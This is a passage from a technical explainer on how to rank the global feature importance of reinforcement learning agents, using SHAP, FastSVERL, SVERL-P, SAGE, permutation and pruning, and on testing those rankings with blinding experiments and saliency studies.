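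Survey statisticians use the same formula. *balance* (2023), which describes a software package for weighting survey data, notes that the formula assumes no correlation between the weights and the outcome. That assumption fails exactly when weighting changes a feature's importance. The formula also becomes unreliable when a few weights are far larger than the rest, according to *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015). A low effective sample size is a good reason to collect more data, but the error bars should come from resampling.

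### Error bars from whole episodes

Successive states are not independent. A car that is 12 metres from a pedestrian was probably 13 metres away a moment earlier, and the two states have nearly the same scores and Q-gaps. If all five hazard states come from a drive in which one pedestrian stepped into the road, the log contains only one encounter.

The *bootstrap* estimates how much a result would vary between samples by drawing new samples, with replacement, from the data at hand. Here the analyst draws ten drives from the ten in the log, so that some appear twice and others not at all, and recomputes the ranking. This needs only each drive's total weight and its weighted sum of scores for each feature. The result differs greatly from what the analyst would get by drawing 100 single states:

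| What the analyst resamples | How often pedestrian distance ranks first | 95% interval for its importance |
|---|---|---|
| Single states | 96% | 0.21 to 0.51 |
| Whole drives | 65% | 0.02 to 0.54 |

The drive with the pedestrian is missing from 35% (0.9¹⁰) of the resampled sets of drives, and in those sets the importance of pedestrian distance falls to 0.02. If the five hazard states came from five different drives, pedestrian distance would rank first in about 99% of the resampled sets. With only one encounter in the log, even resampling by drive gives a rough answer, so it makes sense to record more drives.

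Hao, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference*, compared the two ways of resampling. They estimated a policy's expected return from recorded episodes, which is a different quantity from a feature's importance but involves the same dependence between steps. They knew the true variance of the estimation error from repeated simulation:

| Task | True variance | Resampling episodes | Resampling single steps |
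|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff Walking | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.082 |
| Taxi | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

Resampling single steps can therefore make the estimated variance much too small or much too large. These figures come from millions of episodes, so more data would not have helped. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also recommends resampling whole episodes.

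These error bars show only how the ranking depends on which episodes the agent happened to have. They leave out errors in the Q-values and local scores, and the effect of the baseline data. To include those, the analyst can repeat the whole calculation with new baseline data and, if possible, a second set of Q-values. Whitehouse and colleagues explain an unknown relationship that they must first estimate from data. The analyst does not face this difficulty, because they can query the agent's policy in any state.

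### Scoring more of the states that count

Scoring a state takes much more computation than logging it, so the analyst can log many more drives and score only selected states. A log of 1,000 drives might hold 9,500 cruising states and 500 hazard states. If there is time to score only 100 states, the analyst picks 50 of each kind at random.

Hazards now make up half of the sample instead of a twentieth, so the weights have to correct for this. Each scored cruising state represents 190 logged ones, so its weight is 1 × 190 = 190. Each scored hazard state represents 10, so its weight is 50 × 10 = 500. The averages are still 0.183 and 0.440, but the effective sample size is now 83 instead of 9.5. Without the correction, the averages would be 0.106 and 0.589, which exaggerates the lead of pedestrian distance.

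Another method is to sample states from the log with probability proportional to their Q-gap and take the unweighted average of their scores. Sampling this way already applies the weights, so multiplying the scores by the Q-gap would count it twice.

Both methods need a log with many different hazard states. Of 100 states drawn this way from the original log of 100, about 72 would be copies of the same five hazards. The formula would still give an effective sample size of 100, because it doesn't account for repeated samples, as Elvira and colleagues point out. It makes sense to choose hazard states from as many different drives as possible.

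### States recorded under another policy

Sometimes the analyst can't let the agent drive and has only recordings of a human driver or of an earlier version of the agent. These recordings contain situations in the wrong proportions. To correct this, the weight needs an additional factor:

$$w(s) = \Delta(s)\,\frac{d_\pi(s)}{d_\mu(s)}$$

where d_π is the visitation distribution of the agent and d_μ that of the recorded driver. If hazards make up 10% of the human driver's states and 5% of the agent's, each hazard state gets a factor of 0.5 and each cruising state a factor of 0.95/0.90 ≈ 1.06. The averages are then 0.183 and 0.440 again. Without the factor they would be 0.146 and 0.512.

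The analyst rarely knows these proportions. An older approach divides the agent's probability of each recorded action by the driver's and weights the whole recording by the product of these ratios. Such products soon become useless, because a ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives a weight of almost 14,000. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) proposes weighting individual states by d_π/d_μ instead, so that the weight no longer depends on the length of the recording. *Average-DICE* (2025) estimates d_π/d_μ for each state by averaging the discounted products of action ratios over the recorded visits to that state.

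All these methods need recordings that include every kind of state the agent visits. If the human driver always slowed down long before reaching a pedestrian, weighting the recorded states cannot show which features the agent relies on at close range.

A tempting shortcut is to use only the ratio of action probabilities at the current step, π(s,a)/μ(s,a). Beechey and Şimşek use it as an approximation when they train on old data. But its average over the recorded actions in a given state is

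$$\sum_a \mu(s,a)\,\frac{\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)} = \sum_a \pi(s,a) = 1$$

provided that the recorded driver sometimes takes every action the agent might take. In a large log, the shortcut therefore leaves the mix of states unchanged. In Beechey and Şimşek's experiments it reduced the error somewhat, for reasons that the formula doesn't explain, but states from the agent's own runs gave better results. It also needed care. In a small grid, the corrected scores were less accurate than uncorrected ones until they divided the weights in each batch by their sum, and capping large weights made the results worse.

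If the scores explain the action that the human driver took, the weight should include both the state ratio and the action ratio. It is simpler to put each recorded state into the agent's policy and explain the action that the agent would take.

### How much baseline data SHAP needs

The number of policy evaluations in SHAP is roughly the number of scored states times the number of feature groups times the number of baseline states. Scoring 1,000 states with 2,000 groups and 1,000 baseline states takes two billion evaluations, while using ten baseline states takes 20 million.

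Engelhardt and colleagues measured how much this saving reduces accuracy in six simulated control tasks, one with a moon lander and five with robots that swim, hop, walk or run. The tasks have 8 to 27 features and 2 to 8 action dimensions. Ten recorded episodes per task yielded 10,000 states for the robots and about 1,700 for the lander. The team reduced these to between 1 and 100 baseline states, either by random sampling or by *k-means clustering*, which groups similar states and represents each group by its average. They then scored the same 1,000 states with each baseline set, compared the scores with those from 1,000 baseline states, and repeated everything five times.

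With random sampling, the error fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of baseline states, as expected when averaging independent draws. Clustering gave smaller errors. The team's fitted curves put the typical error with ten random states at 0.07 to 0.16 standard deviations of the action, depending on the task. Using ten cluster centres instead reduced this error by about half in five tasks and by three quarters in Swimmer. Clustering took tens of seconds at most, while the whole calculation took hours for the larger robots.

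Engelhardt and colleagues conclude that five baseline states can be enough because the error is well below the standard deviation of the SHAP values. This standard is lenient for a ranking. For the hopping robot, the fitted curve gives an error of 0.22 with five random states, while the global importance of its features reaches only about 0.4. An error that large could easily reorder features with similar scores, and, as with the signed mean, scoring more states may not remove it.

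A small random baseline can miss rare situations. Five random states from the driving log have a 77% chance of including no hazard. SHAP would then never replace a distant pedestrian with a close one, so it could badly underestimate how much the agent relies on seeing a clear road. If the baseline uses cluster centres instead, each centre's weight should be proportional to the number of states it represents. Otherwise, a small cluster of hazards will have too much influence on the baseline.

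The advantage of clustering may not hold everywhere. In *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) tested several ways of choosing baseline data on more than 50 datasets for ordinary prediction tasks. They found no consistent benefit from clustering with *k-medoids*, which represents each group by one of its members instead of an average. *Kernel thinning*, which picks a subset whose distribution closely matches the full data, worked better. It matched the accuracy of random sampling with a half to a third as many baseline points, and it could reduce 20,000 points to 128 in under a second. The two studies differ in both their data and their form of clustering, so it's hard to say why their results disagree. According to both, a random choice of baseline data can change the feature ranking. A practical check is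 to double the number of baseline states and see whether the order changes.

### Training a network to produce the scores

SHAP starts from scratch for every state. The trained networks of Beechey and Şimşek, who published their method as FastSVERL in November 2025, avoid this. For behaviour attributions the method works in three steps:

1. Train a first network on states with masked features, so that it learns the conditional value v_s(C) of each action's probability for any group C of visible features.
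2. Train a second network to output a score φ̂ᵢ for every feature. For random states, actions and groups of features, training minimises
$$\Big(v_s(C) - v_s(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in C}\hat\phi_i(s,a)\Big)^2$$
so that the scores of the features in each group add up, as nearly as possible, to the effect of revealing that group. Very small and very large groups come up most often.
3. Compare the sum of all the scores with the total effect v_s(F) − v_s(∅), and divide any difference equally among the features.

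The vacuum cleaner at 5% charge shows why this produces Shapley values. Revealing only the battery charge raised the probability of docking by 0.65, and revealing only the distance raised it by 0.05. A perfectly trained second network outputs these two numbers, which add up to 0.70, but revealing both features raises the probability by 0.80. Adding half of the missing 0.10 to each output gives the Shapley values, 0.70 for battery charge and 0.10 for distance.

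The last step can also make features that the agent ignores appear important. If the difference comes from a training error, these features receive a share of it too, and taking absolute values counts that share as importance.

Outcome attributions need another network that estimates the return when the agent lacks some features in one particular state. Training it takes much more computation than training the first network.

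Beechey and Şimşek tested accuracy on small versions of the code-breaking game Mastermind, for which they could compute exact Shapley values. With 8 features and 53 states, the mean squared error fell below 0.01 for all three types of network. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, so staying below this threshold doesn't guarantee the correct order for features whose scores differ by less than 0.1. Errors in the first network also carried over to the second. The largest version they could check exactly had 15 features and over 100,000 states, and they could check only its behaviour and prediction attributions.

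They also trained on versions with 24 to 36 features and between 43 million and 280 billion possible states. For behaviour attributions, the first network needed 1.1 to 1.3 million training updates and the second 0.7 to 0.8 million, with no clear increase from the smallest version to the largest. Training converged reliably, but a low final loss shows only that the second network agrees with the first. In a separate test on grids of different sizes, the number of updates grew with the number of states but hardly at all with the number of features. They did not record how many hours the computation took, so it is difficult to compare directly with SHAP.

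A variant leaves out the first network. Each time training the second network requires v_s(C), it picks a random logged state that matches *s* on the visible features and uses the agent's action probability there. Single values are noisy, but the noise averages out over training. In the 8-feature game, the variant halved the total training time and was as accurate as training with exact values. It saves little for outcome attributions, where most of the computation is in other steps.

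As Rachum and colleagues note, FastSVERL shares computation across states but introduces approximation error. SHAP is probably easier to use for a ranking based on 1,000 scored states. FastSVERL seems better suited to hundreds of thousands of states, or to an agent that is still learning, because its networks can keep training as the policy changes. Their scores aren't interchangeable, since FastSVERL fills in hidden features conditionally and SHAP usually does so marginally.

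FastSVERL's networks train on states in proportion to how often the agent visits them, so its scores could be less accurate for rare states. A weighted ranking makes this weakness more serious. In the driving example, hazards would account for 5% of the training but 72% of the ranking. Training the second network on more hazard states is a safe remedy, because the correct scores for a state do not depend on how often it appears in training. Doing the same with the first network would change the averages it learns, and therefore the baseline.

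## Measuring global importance by removing features

Weighting behaviour attributions by the Q-gap estimates how much a feature matters to the agent. A more direct approach is to hide the feature and measure how much return the agent loses. This loss already reflects how much each decision affects return, so the analyst doesn't need a separate weight.

### Averaging outcome attributions

The method closest to the weighted average is to average signed outcome attributions over visited states. The features' means add up to the average return that the agent would lose if it could not observe its current state. Beechey and colleagues leave open whether these means are useful.

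Gridworld-B, a small example from the 2023 paper, shows how this works. States 2, 3 and 4 form a column that leads north to the goal. State 1 is west of state 2 and has a wall to its north. The agent starts in state 1 or 2 with equal probability. It loses 1 point for each move, including moves into a wall, and gains 10 at the goal. The best policy is to go east from state 1 and north from the other states. State 1 therefore accounts for 1/7 of visits and each of the others for 2/7.

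If both coordinates are hidden in state 1, the agent follows its average behaviour and goes north with probability 6/7. It needs seven attempts on average to get out, so its expected return is 0 instead of 6. Seeing only y narrows the state to 1 or 2, which raises the probability of going east to 1/3 and the expected return to 4. Seeing only x identifies state 1, which gives the full return of 6. Revealing x therefore adds 6 to the return when y is hidden and 2 when y is visible, so its Shapley value is the average, 4. Revealing y adds 4 when x is hidden and 0 when x is visible, so its Shapley value is 2.

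Repeating the calculation in every state gives averages of 0.71 for x and 0.29 for y. They add up to 1 point, the average loss from blindness in the current state.

The definition hides the features every time the agent is in the state being explained, so an agent that bumps into the wall still cannot see them on its next attempt. If they were hidden for only one step, the scores in state 1 would be 0.76 and 0.10 instead of 4 and 2. The earlier formula, which multiplies behaviour attributions by Q-values, measures this one-step loss. It matches the full definition only if the agent does not return to the same state, which is usually a safe assumption for a robot with many continuous sensor readings.

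Averaging a feature's scores can hide its importance, because negative scores cancel positive ones. In the Taxi game, an agent picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. Beechey and colleagues found that knowing the destination reduced the expected return in a state where the passenger was still waiting, because an agent that doesn't know where the passenger is may drive towards the destination too early. Once the passenger is on board, knowing the destination helps. Reporting the positive and negative parts of the average separately would show both effects.

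Computing these scores from the full definition requires the extra network mentioned earlier. Beechey and Şimşek train it either on new runs of the partly blind agent or on stored experience. Stored experience trained it faster in their test, but this works only if that experience covers the situations the partly blind agent's actions lead to. An analyst who already has good Q-values and behaviour attributions for every action can skip this training by using the one-step formula.

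### Hiding features in every state

A missing sensor is usually missing all the time. The global version of SVERL-P (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning: Performance), which Beechey and colleagues proposed in 2023, measures the effect of hiding features everywhere:

1. Choose a group C of features that stay visible.
2. Derive the policy π_C. In each state, it averages the original action probabilities over all visited states with the same visible values.
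3. Run π_C from a state *s* to the end of the episode and record the expected return, v_s(C) = E[G | S₀ = s].
4. Repeat this for every group of features, and compute each feature's Shapley value in state *s*.
5. Average the Shapley values over the original agent's visitation distribution.

Only steps 2 and 3 differ from the local method, which uses π_C in one state and the original policy elsewhere. The table compares the two methods in Gridworld-B:

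| State | Share of visits | x, hidden in this state only | y, hidden in this state only | x, hidden everywhere | y, hidden everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/7 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 4.50 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2/7 | 0.33 | −0.17 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 2/7 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 2/7 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Average over visits | | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.36 |

Beechey and colleagues report global values of 1.43 for x and 0.64 for y, which differ from those in the last row of the table. Swapping the visit shares of states 1 and 2 gives their figures exactly, so they probably made an error in the final averaging. The visit shares in the table come from their 2025 paper, which appears to use the same grid. In both sets of values, the x-coordinate is more than twice as important as y.

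In this grid a wrong move only wastes a step, so the losses from different states add up. For example, the 4.50 for x in state 1 is the sum of x's four one-state scores. The global averages are higher only because each row includes all later losses, so the loss from removing a feature in state 4 appears in all four rows.

Averaging over starting states instead gives 2.5 for x and 1 for y. These sum to the 3.5 points the agent loses per episode if it never sees its coordinates. Beechey and colleagues advise against averaging this way because it gives too much weight to the starting states, especially in tasks that never end. But for tasks with clear episodes, points per episode seem easier to interpret.

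The two methods can give completely different results when mistakes build up. Suppose the vacuum cleaner has ten chances to turn for home before its battery runs out, and normally takes the first. Hiding the charge in any one of these states doesn't change the outcome, so the battery's average outcome score is zero. If the charge is hidden in all ten and the vacuum cleaner turns for home with probability 0.1 each time, it misses every chance in 35% of runs. At fifty points per failure, it loses about 17 points on average. The one-state losses can also add up to more than the total loss. For example, a car that can't see hazards at two dangerous junctions can still crash only once, but adding the losses from each junction can count two crashes.

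Global SVERL-P has practical difficulties of its own. If an altered agent reaches a situation where its visible readings match no state the original agent visited, step 2 gives no result. π_C also has to sample its actions. If it always chose the most likely one, the blind agent in state 1 of Gridworld-B would walk into the wall forever.

A feature can also score low even if it has a large effect on the return. Rachum and colleagues point out that SVERL-P measures only how useful a feature is for making good decisions. Thick carpet may drain the vacuum cleaner's battery, but a carpet sensor scores zero if the best action is the same on every type of floor.

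The number of altered policies doubles with each additional feature. Ten features require 1,024 policies, which is feasible with a fast simulator. For the walking robot with 27 features, an analyst would have to sample. Revealing the features in 100 random orders involves about 2,600 altered policies, or 260,000 episodes at 100 per policy. Even that may be too few episodes. If returns have a standard deviation of 50 points across episodes, the estimated difference between two policies has a standard error of about 7 points. Averaging over many orders reduces this noise, as does giving both policies the same starting states and random events.

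### SAGE

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, developed a similar method for models that make predictions. Their method, SAGE (Shapley Additive Global Importance), measures how much each feature reduces the model's loss, a number that grows with its errors. The characteristic function is

$$v(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_C(X_C), Y)\big]$$

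where Y is the correct answer, ℓ is the loss, f_C(X_C) is the model's average prediction given the visible features, and f_∅ is its average prediction with no features. The Shapley values add up to the total reduction in loss.

By linearity, each SAGE value is the average of local Shapley values of the loss. Covert and colleagues estimate this average without computing each local value accurately. They repeatedly draw a random case and a random order of features, reveal the features one by one, and record how much the loss falls each time. Errors in single draws largely cancel out in the average. Covert and colleagues suggest stopping when the largest standard error is about 1% of the range of the SAGE values. This shortcut doesn't work for mean absolute attributions, because their errors don't cancel.

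SAGE can also rank an agent's features from logged states alone, given a suitable loss. If the loss is the squared error in reproducing the agent's action probabilities, conditional SAGE gives each feature's average contribution to the action taken, the measure recommended earlier for agents with a few discrete actions. If the loss is the drop in Q-value when the agent acts on the visible features alone, SAGE gives the one-step version of the averaged outcome attributions. This may be the way to get a ranking in points with the least computation. But SAGE never runs the altered agent, so it would not count the vacuum cleaner's ten missed chances.

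Here too, removed features can be filled in conditionally or marginally. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) objects that conditional SAGE can credit features the model doesn't use. Covert and colleagues acknowledge this and consider it desirable in some cases, but their sampling algorithm fills in features marginally.

### Removing one feature at a time

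Removing one feature at a time, while keeping all the others visible, takes one test per feature instead of one for every group of features.

*Permutation importance*, which Leo Breiman introduced for random forest models, shuffles one feature's values among the recorded cases and measures how much worse the model performs. With a log of an agent's states, the analyst can shuffle the battery readings and count how often the chosen action changes. This needs no simulator, but it measures only changes in behaviour, so the analyst still has to weight them by what is at stake. The analyst can instead feed the agent shuffled readings while it runs and record its return, which already reflects the stakes.

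Like marginal filling-in, shuffling can produce combinations of readings that never occur. *FORTE* (2026), which describes a system for evaluating features in Pinterest's recommendation models, notes that such inputs can distort the scores of correlated features. Shuffling only among similar cases avoids this but requires a model of how the features depend on one another. Retraining without each feature is too slow for a daily check, so Pinterest's team confirms removals with live experiments on users.

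Removing features one at a time understates the importance of features that overlap. Suppose that the vacuum cleaner has two charge sensors that always give the same reading, and that losing both makes the agent earn 50 fewer points per run. With conditional filling-in, hiding either sensor has no effect, because the other reveals its value. Both sensors score zero, although the agent needs charge readings. Shapley values give each sensor 25. If the features instead complement each other, so that the agent needs both to earn the 50 points, removing either one loses all 50 and the scores add up to 100.

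With marginal filling-in, the result depends on how the agent's program uses the two sensors. If the program sends the agent home when either sensor shows a low charge, replacing one reading may do little harm, so both sensors can score too low.

Equal credit isn't always the most useful either. If the second sensor copies the first, an engineer may want to give the first all the credit. Frye and colleagues allow this by averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects. In census data, sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value for predicting income, but it had the largest value of any feature when age, sex, race and native country were placed before the other features. This is because sex helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours.

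None of these scores can automatically be used to decide which sensors to remove. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns against using a global Shapley score this way and cites counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen. For example, the two charge sensors each have a Shapley value of 25, but removing one of them does not reduce the agent's performance.

### A sepsis-treatment agent

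*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) removed features from an agent that treats simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The simulation, a benchmark built from about 17,000 intensive-care records, has 716 patient conditions, each described by 47 features. The agent has 25 actions, each pairing one of five doses of intravenous fluid with one of five doses of drugs that raise blood pressure. Its only reward is 1 point if the patient survives.

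COOL-MC is a program that maps every state the agent can reach and the probability of each transition. It then calculates the chance of survival exactly, so the results contain no noise from a limited number of episodes. The trained agent's patients survive with probability 0.8751, the highest that any policy can achieve, and the worst possible policy gives 0.633. Removing a feature therefore can't raise survival, and can't lower it by more than 0.242.

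Gross removed each feature by *pruning*, which sets all the connections from that input to zero. COOL-MC then rebuilt the map for the altered agent and recalculated survival. Removing the amount of intravenous fluid that the patient had received in the previous four hours lowered survival by far the most. In a separate permutation test, which measured changes in the chosen action, the same feature ranked first in 93.4% of states.

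Gross concludes that the agent relies mainly on earlier doses rather than on the patient's changing condition. It may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose, a strategy that could fail in patients whose earlier treatment was a poor guide to their condition. The survival rate, which was already optimal, did not show this.

The evidence that previous fluid matters is strong, because removing it changes both the agent's actions and the patients' survival. It is harder to show that the patient's condition matters little by removing single features, because many vital signs and laboratory values overlap. Each may score low even if the agent depends heavily on them as a group. A better test would be to remove all of them at once and compare the drop with the one from removing previous fluid, which takes only one more calculation.

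Pruning a feature has the same effect as feeding the network a constant zero for it, and the meaning of zero depends on how the inputs are scaled. If zero is the average, pruning hides the feature fairly neutrally. If the inputs are unscaled, the agent behaves as if every patient had just received no fluid. Similarly, pruning an unscaled battery reading would make the vacuum cleaner act as if its charge were always 0%, and it might never leave its dock. The resulting loss would measure the effect of a false reading.

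The 93.4% figure gives every state equal weight, regardless of how many patients pass through it. Gross also reports that every patient reaches at least one state in which previous fluid ranks first, but this is unsurprising for a feature that ranks first in nearly all states. The share of treatment decisions in which previous fluid ranks first would be more informative, because it would weight states by how often patients reach them.

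### Choosing a method

The methods differ most in whether they let the altered agent act:

| Method | Main cost | Needs a simulator? | Two sensors that always agree | Does the agent enter unfamiliar states? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of behaviour attributions | Local scores and Q-values | No | Equal credit if conditional; depends on the program if marginal | No |
| Averaged outcome attributions | Local scores and Q-values, or an extra network | Not with good Q-values | Same | Only through the consequences of one blind state |
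| Global SVERL-P | One altered policy per group of features | Yes | Equal credit | Often |
| Permutation of logged states | One pass through the log per feature | No | Depends on the program | No, but it receives impossible inputs |
| Pruning, with the return measured | One altered policy per feature | Yes, or an exact model | Depends on the program | Often |

The unfamiliar states an agent enters after losing a feature are useful for studying sensor failure, because the damage occurs there, but they make it harder to tell what guides the agent in normal operation. For example, a walking robot may fall over within the first second if it loses any one of the features that keep it upright. Those features then get nearly the same score, regardless of how much each contributes to walking well.

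The weighted average is the practical choice when the analyst has only recordings, or when the agent has many features and each episode is slow to run. With a simulator, it makes sense to start by removing one feature at a time, which takes 47 altered policies for the sepsis agent. Global SVERL-P is worth the extra computation when features overlap or losses build up over many steps, and grouping the features can make it feasible. The sepsis agent's 47 features fall into about ten medical categories, such as vital signs, blood gases and fluid balance. Treating each category as one feature would reduce the number of altered policies from 141 trillion to 1,024.

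## Testing whether the ranking is right

If a ranking shows which features an agent needs to earn reward, hiding a feature near the top should reduce the agent's reward more than hiding one near the bottom. Researchers can check this with a simulator, but few have done so.

### The blinding experiment

The most direct test comes from Engelhardt and colleagues, who presented it at a conference on explainable AI in Malta in July 2024. They used the six control tasks on which they had also measured how much baseline data SHAP needs, with one trained agent per task:

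1. They ran the agent for ten episodes to collect 1,000 baseline states.
2. They ran it for ten more episodes, drew 1,000 states at random and computed their SHAP values.
3. They averaged the absolute values with equal weights, after dividing by the standard deviation of each action dimension.
4. They *blinded* the agent to one feature by fixing it at its average over the scored states, ran 100 episodes, and recorded the average return. They repeated this for every feature.

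If important features matter for the return, hiding them should leave a low return, so a good ranking produces a strongly negative correlation:

| Task | Features | Normal return | Correlation of importance with blinded return | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | 354 | −0.91 | −0.98 to −0.57 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 279 | −0.83 | −0.97 to −0.30 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 4,470 | −0.69 | −0.88 to −0.31 |
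| Ant | 27 | 5,967 | −0.56 | −0.77 to −0.22 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 12,098 | −0.53 | −0.81 to −0.07 |
| Hopper | 11 | 3,660 | −0.04 | −0.62 to +0.58 |

The intervals in the last column come from Fisher's standard formula, not from the paper. The formula treats an agent's features as independent observations, which they are not, so the intervals are only a guide to how little 8 or 17 data points can establish.

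Even so, the correlation is clearly negative in five of the six tasks, so a plain average of absolute SHAP values does contain information about the return. Importance accounts for 83% of the variation in blinded returns in Swimmer but only 28% in HalfCheetah. In the harder tasks, Engelhardt and colleagues found many low-importance features whose loss lowered the return more than the loss of higher-ranked features did.

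The test used Pearson's correlation, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line. A rank correlation would have suited the question better, because a ranking only has to get the order right. With eight features, one extreme point can also produce much of a Pearson correlation.

The average return can also mislead. When the swimming robot's observations left out the angle of its front segment, its episodes went either very well or very badly, so the average fell between the two groups and represented neither. The robot has to swing its rear joint to the side opposite its front tip. Its observations still included how fast the tip was turning, but that speed is zero at both ends of the swing, so it did not show which side the tip was on. When the robot swung the joint to the wrong side, it came to a standstill.

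Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment since. Gross comes closest, removing single features from the sepsis agent and recalculating survival, but doesn't report how well a ranking by local scores predicts the losses across all 47 features. Qian and colleagues measure the performance of the simpler policies they build from SHAP values and evaluate them in a human study, but they don't test the order in which the values rank the features.

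### Why Hopper failed

Hopper is a one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling. Hiding any one of its 11 features drastically reduced its return, by almost the same amount each time. The importance scores ranged from close to zero to about 0.4, but there was hardly any difference in returns for them to predict.

Episodes in the robot tasks last up to 1,000 steps, and some end early if a reading leaves a permitted range. A robot that falls after 50 steps loses most of its return, whichever missing feature made it fall. Engelhardt and colleagues watched recordings from all the tasks of cases where losing a feature with low importance greatly reduced the return. In every case, the robot fell over or the episode ended early.

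The Hopper result shows that the ranking isn't useful for predicting what happens when a sensor fails permanently. The ranking could still be right about ordinary hopping. A gentler test, such as hiding each feature for only five steps at a time and counting the falls, might reveal differences between the features.

To find out whether hopping itself requires every feature, Engelhardt and colleagues trained Hopper agents from scratch, each with one feature set to zero throughout. None matched the original agent's return of 3,660, but most reached about 3,000 or more. The exceptions were the agents without the torso angle, the thigh angle or the turning speed of the foot. An agent trained without one feature can therefore usually compensate for its absence, although the original agent had come to depend on all of them.

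The original agent's importance scores correlated at 0.21 with the retrained agents' returns, which is indistinguishable from zero with 11 features. Engelhardt and colleagues did not expect a relationship, because the scores describe a different agent. An engineer deciding which sensors to leave off the next robot should therefore not rely on a ranking for the current one.

They suspect that the failures are related to interactions between features, and that they are more likely in tasks where a small error can end in a fall. Swimmer fits this idea because a swimming robot can't fall. HalfCheetah fits it less well, because its episodes never end early but its correlation is weaker than that of Walker2d, whose episodes can. The intervals are so wide that the order of those two tasks may be due to chance.

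### Harmless one at a time

Engelhardt and colleagues also report that hiding several features together often ruined performance completely, even when hiding each one alone had done little harm. They give no figures for this.

There are at least two likely reasons. Features can carry the same information, like the vacuum cleaner's two charge sensors, so either one can make up for the loss of the other. Small errors can also add up. Suppose a robot can recover from any lean of less than 10 degrees, and hiding each feature adds 4 degrees of lean. The robot stays upright with any two features hidden, at 8 degrees, but falls with any three hidden, at 12 degrees, even if no two features carry the same information.

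Hiding one feature at a time can make accurate scores look wrong, so a fairer test also hides the top two, three or five features together. Global SVERL-P, by Beechey and colleagues, extends this to every combination of features.

### Would state weights have helped?

Engelhardt and colleagues used equal weights throughout. Larger weights for critical states might have given better correlations, but nobody has tried this, so what follows is inference.

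The argument for weighting states is that balance matters most when the robot is about to fall. Suppose the torso angle has an absolute score of 0.10 in a normal stride and 0.50 when the robot leans dangerously. If 10 of 1,000 logged states are dangerous, the equal-weight average is 0.104. Weighting each of those 10 states 50 times as heavily as the others raises the average to 0.234, which could move the torso angle up several places in the ranking.

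But if the robot never leans dangerously in the log, the average is 0.10 whatever the weights are. The Hopper agent's return had a standard deviation of only 6 points over 100 episodes, so the agent probably never came near a fall. Like the vacuum cleaner without its battery reading, a blinded Hopper fails in states that the original agent never visited.

Weights therefore seem unlikely to fix the Hopper result. They are more likely to help with the Ant agent, whose return had a standard deviation of 810 points. Some of its episodes presumably went badly, and the log may include the moments when they did. For weights to help with Hopper, the sample would probably also need states from the blinded agents' runs.

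The plain Q-gap would also be a poor weight for these tasks, because the agents choose continuous joint torques and would never apply the worst possible one. A more relevant weight would be the drop in Q-value from the agent's own action to the one it takes with the feature hidden.

### Changing the game

Blinding an agent to a feature tests whether the feature matters. People usually go further and infer why it matters. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how reliable such inferences are. It reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that were based on saliency maps, all from 11 of the papers. In 40 of them, researchers used the map to explain what the agent had learned. Only three claims had any further experimental support.

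Atrey and colleagues tested three claims of this kind with a version of the Atari games in which they could move objects. Moving objects avoids a weakness of blurring or masking the screen, which can produce images the game would never show.

In Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and scores well by opening a tunnel through the wall. The tunnel was highly salient, but its saliency depended on where it was, which gave little support to the idea that the agent had learned to recognise tunnels in general and aim at them. If it had, moving the wall sideways should have moved the saliency with it. Instead, the saliency on the tunnel weakened when the wall moved left and strengthened when it moved right. Mirroring the whole scene, including the ball and the paddle, did not preserve the pattern either.

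The second test used Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues changed the display in four ways: occasionally resetting it to zero, replacing it with random numbers, holding it constant, or making it count down from 3,000. All four changes reduced the agent's reward, by different amounts, while the saliency of the score stayed much the same. Correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and only one was statistically significant.

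This result is less damaging to a global ranking than it may look. The displayed score would have ranked high, and the agent did depend on it. But the size of the saliency did not indicate how much harm a particular change would do. The experiment also varied only one feature, so it can't show whether saliency ranks different features correctly.

In the third test, enemies close to the player seemed more salient, as if the agent were watching for collisions. But an enemy's distance had no consistent relationship with its saliency over 1,000 frames, and moving the enemies closer or farther away had almost no effect. A simple calculation on the recorded frames could have ruled out the pattern people thought they saw.

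The same caution applies to the labels in a ranking. If "distance to the nearest pedestrian" ranks first for a driving agent, its score shows only that the reading changes the car's actions, though the label may lead readers to conclude that the car brakes for pedestrians. To test that conclusion, an analyst could place a pedestrian at various distances in the simulator, on both sides of the road, and check whether the car slows down each time.

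### Removing inputs in order of importance

Most newer tests, called *faithfulness* tests, remove inputs in the order given by their scores and measure how the output changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that researchers have measured faithfulness in several ways that are not equivalent. One measures how much the output drops when the top features are removed, and another measures how much it drops when only the top features are kept. A third checks for efficiency, which Shapley values have by definition, so passing it is no evidence that a ranking based on them is right.

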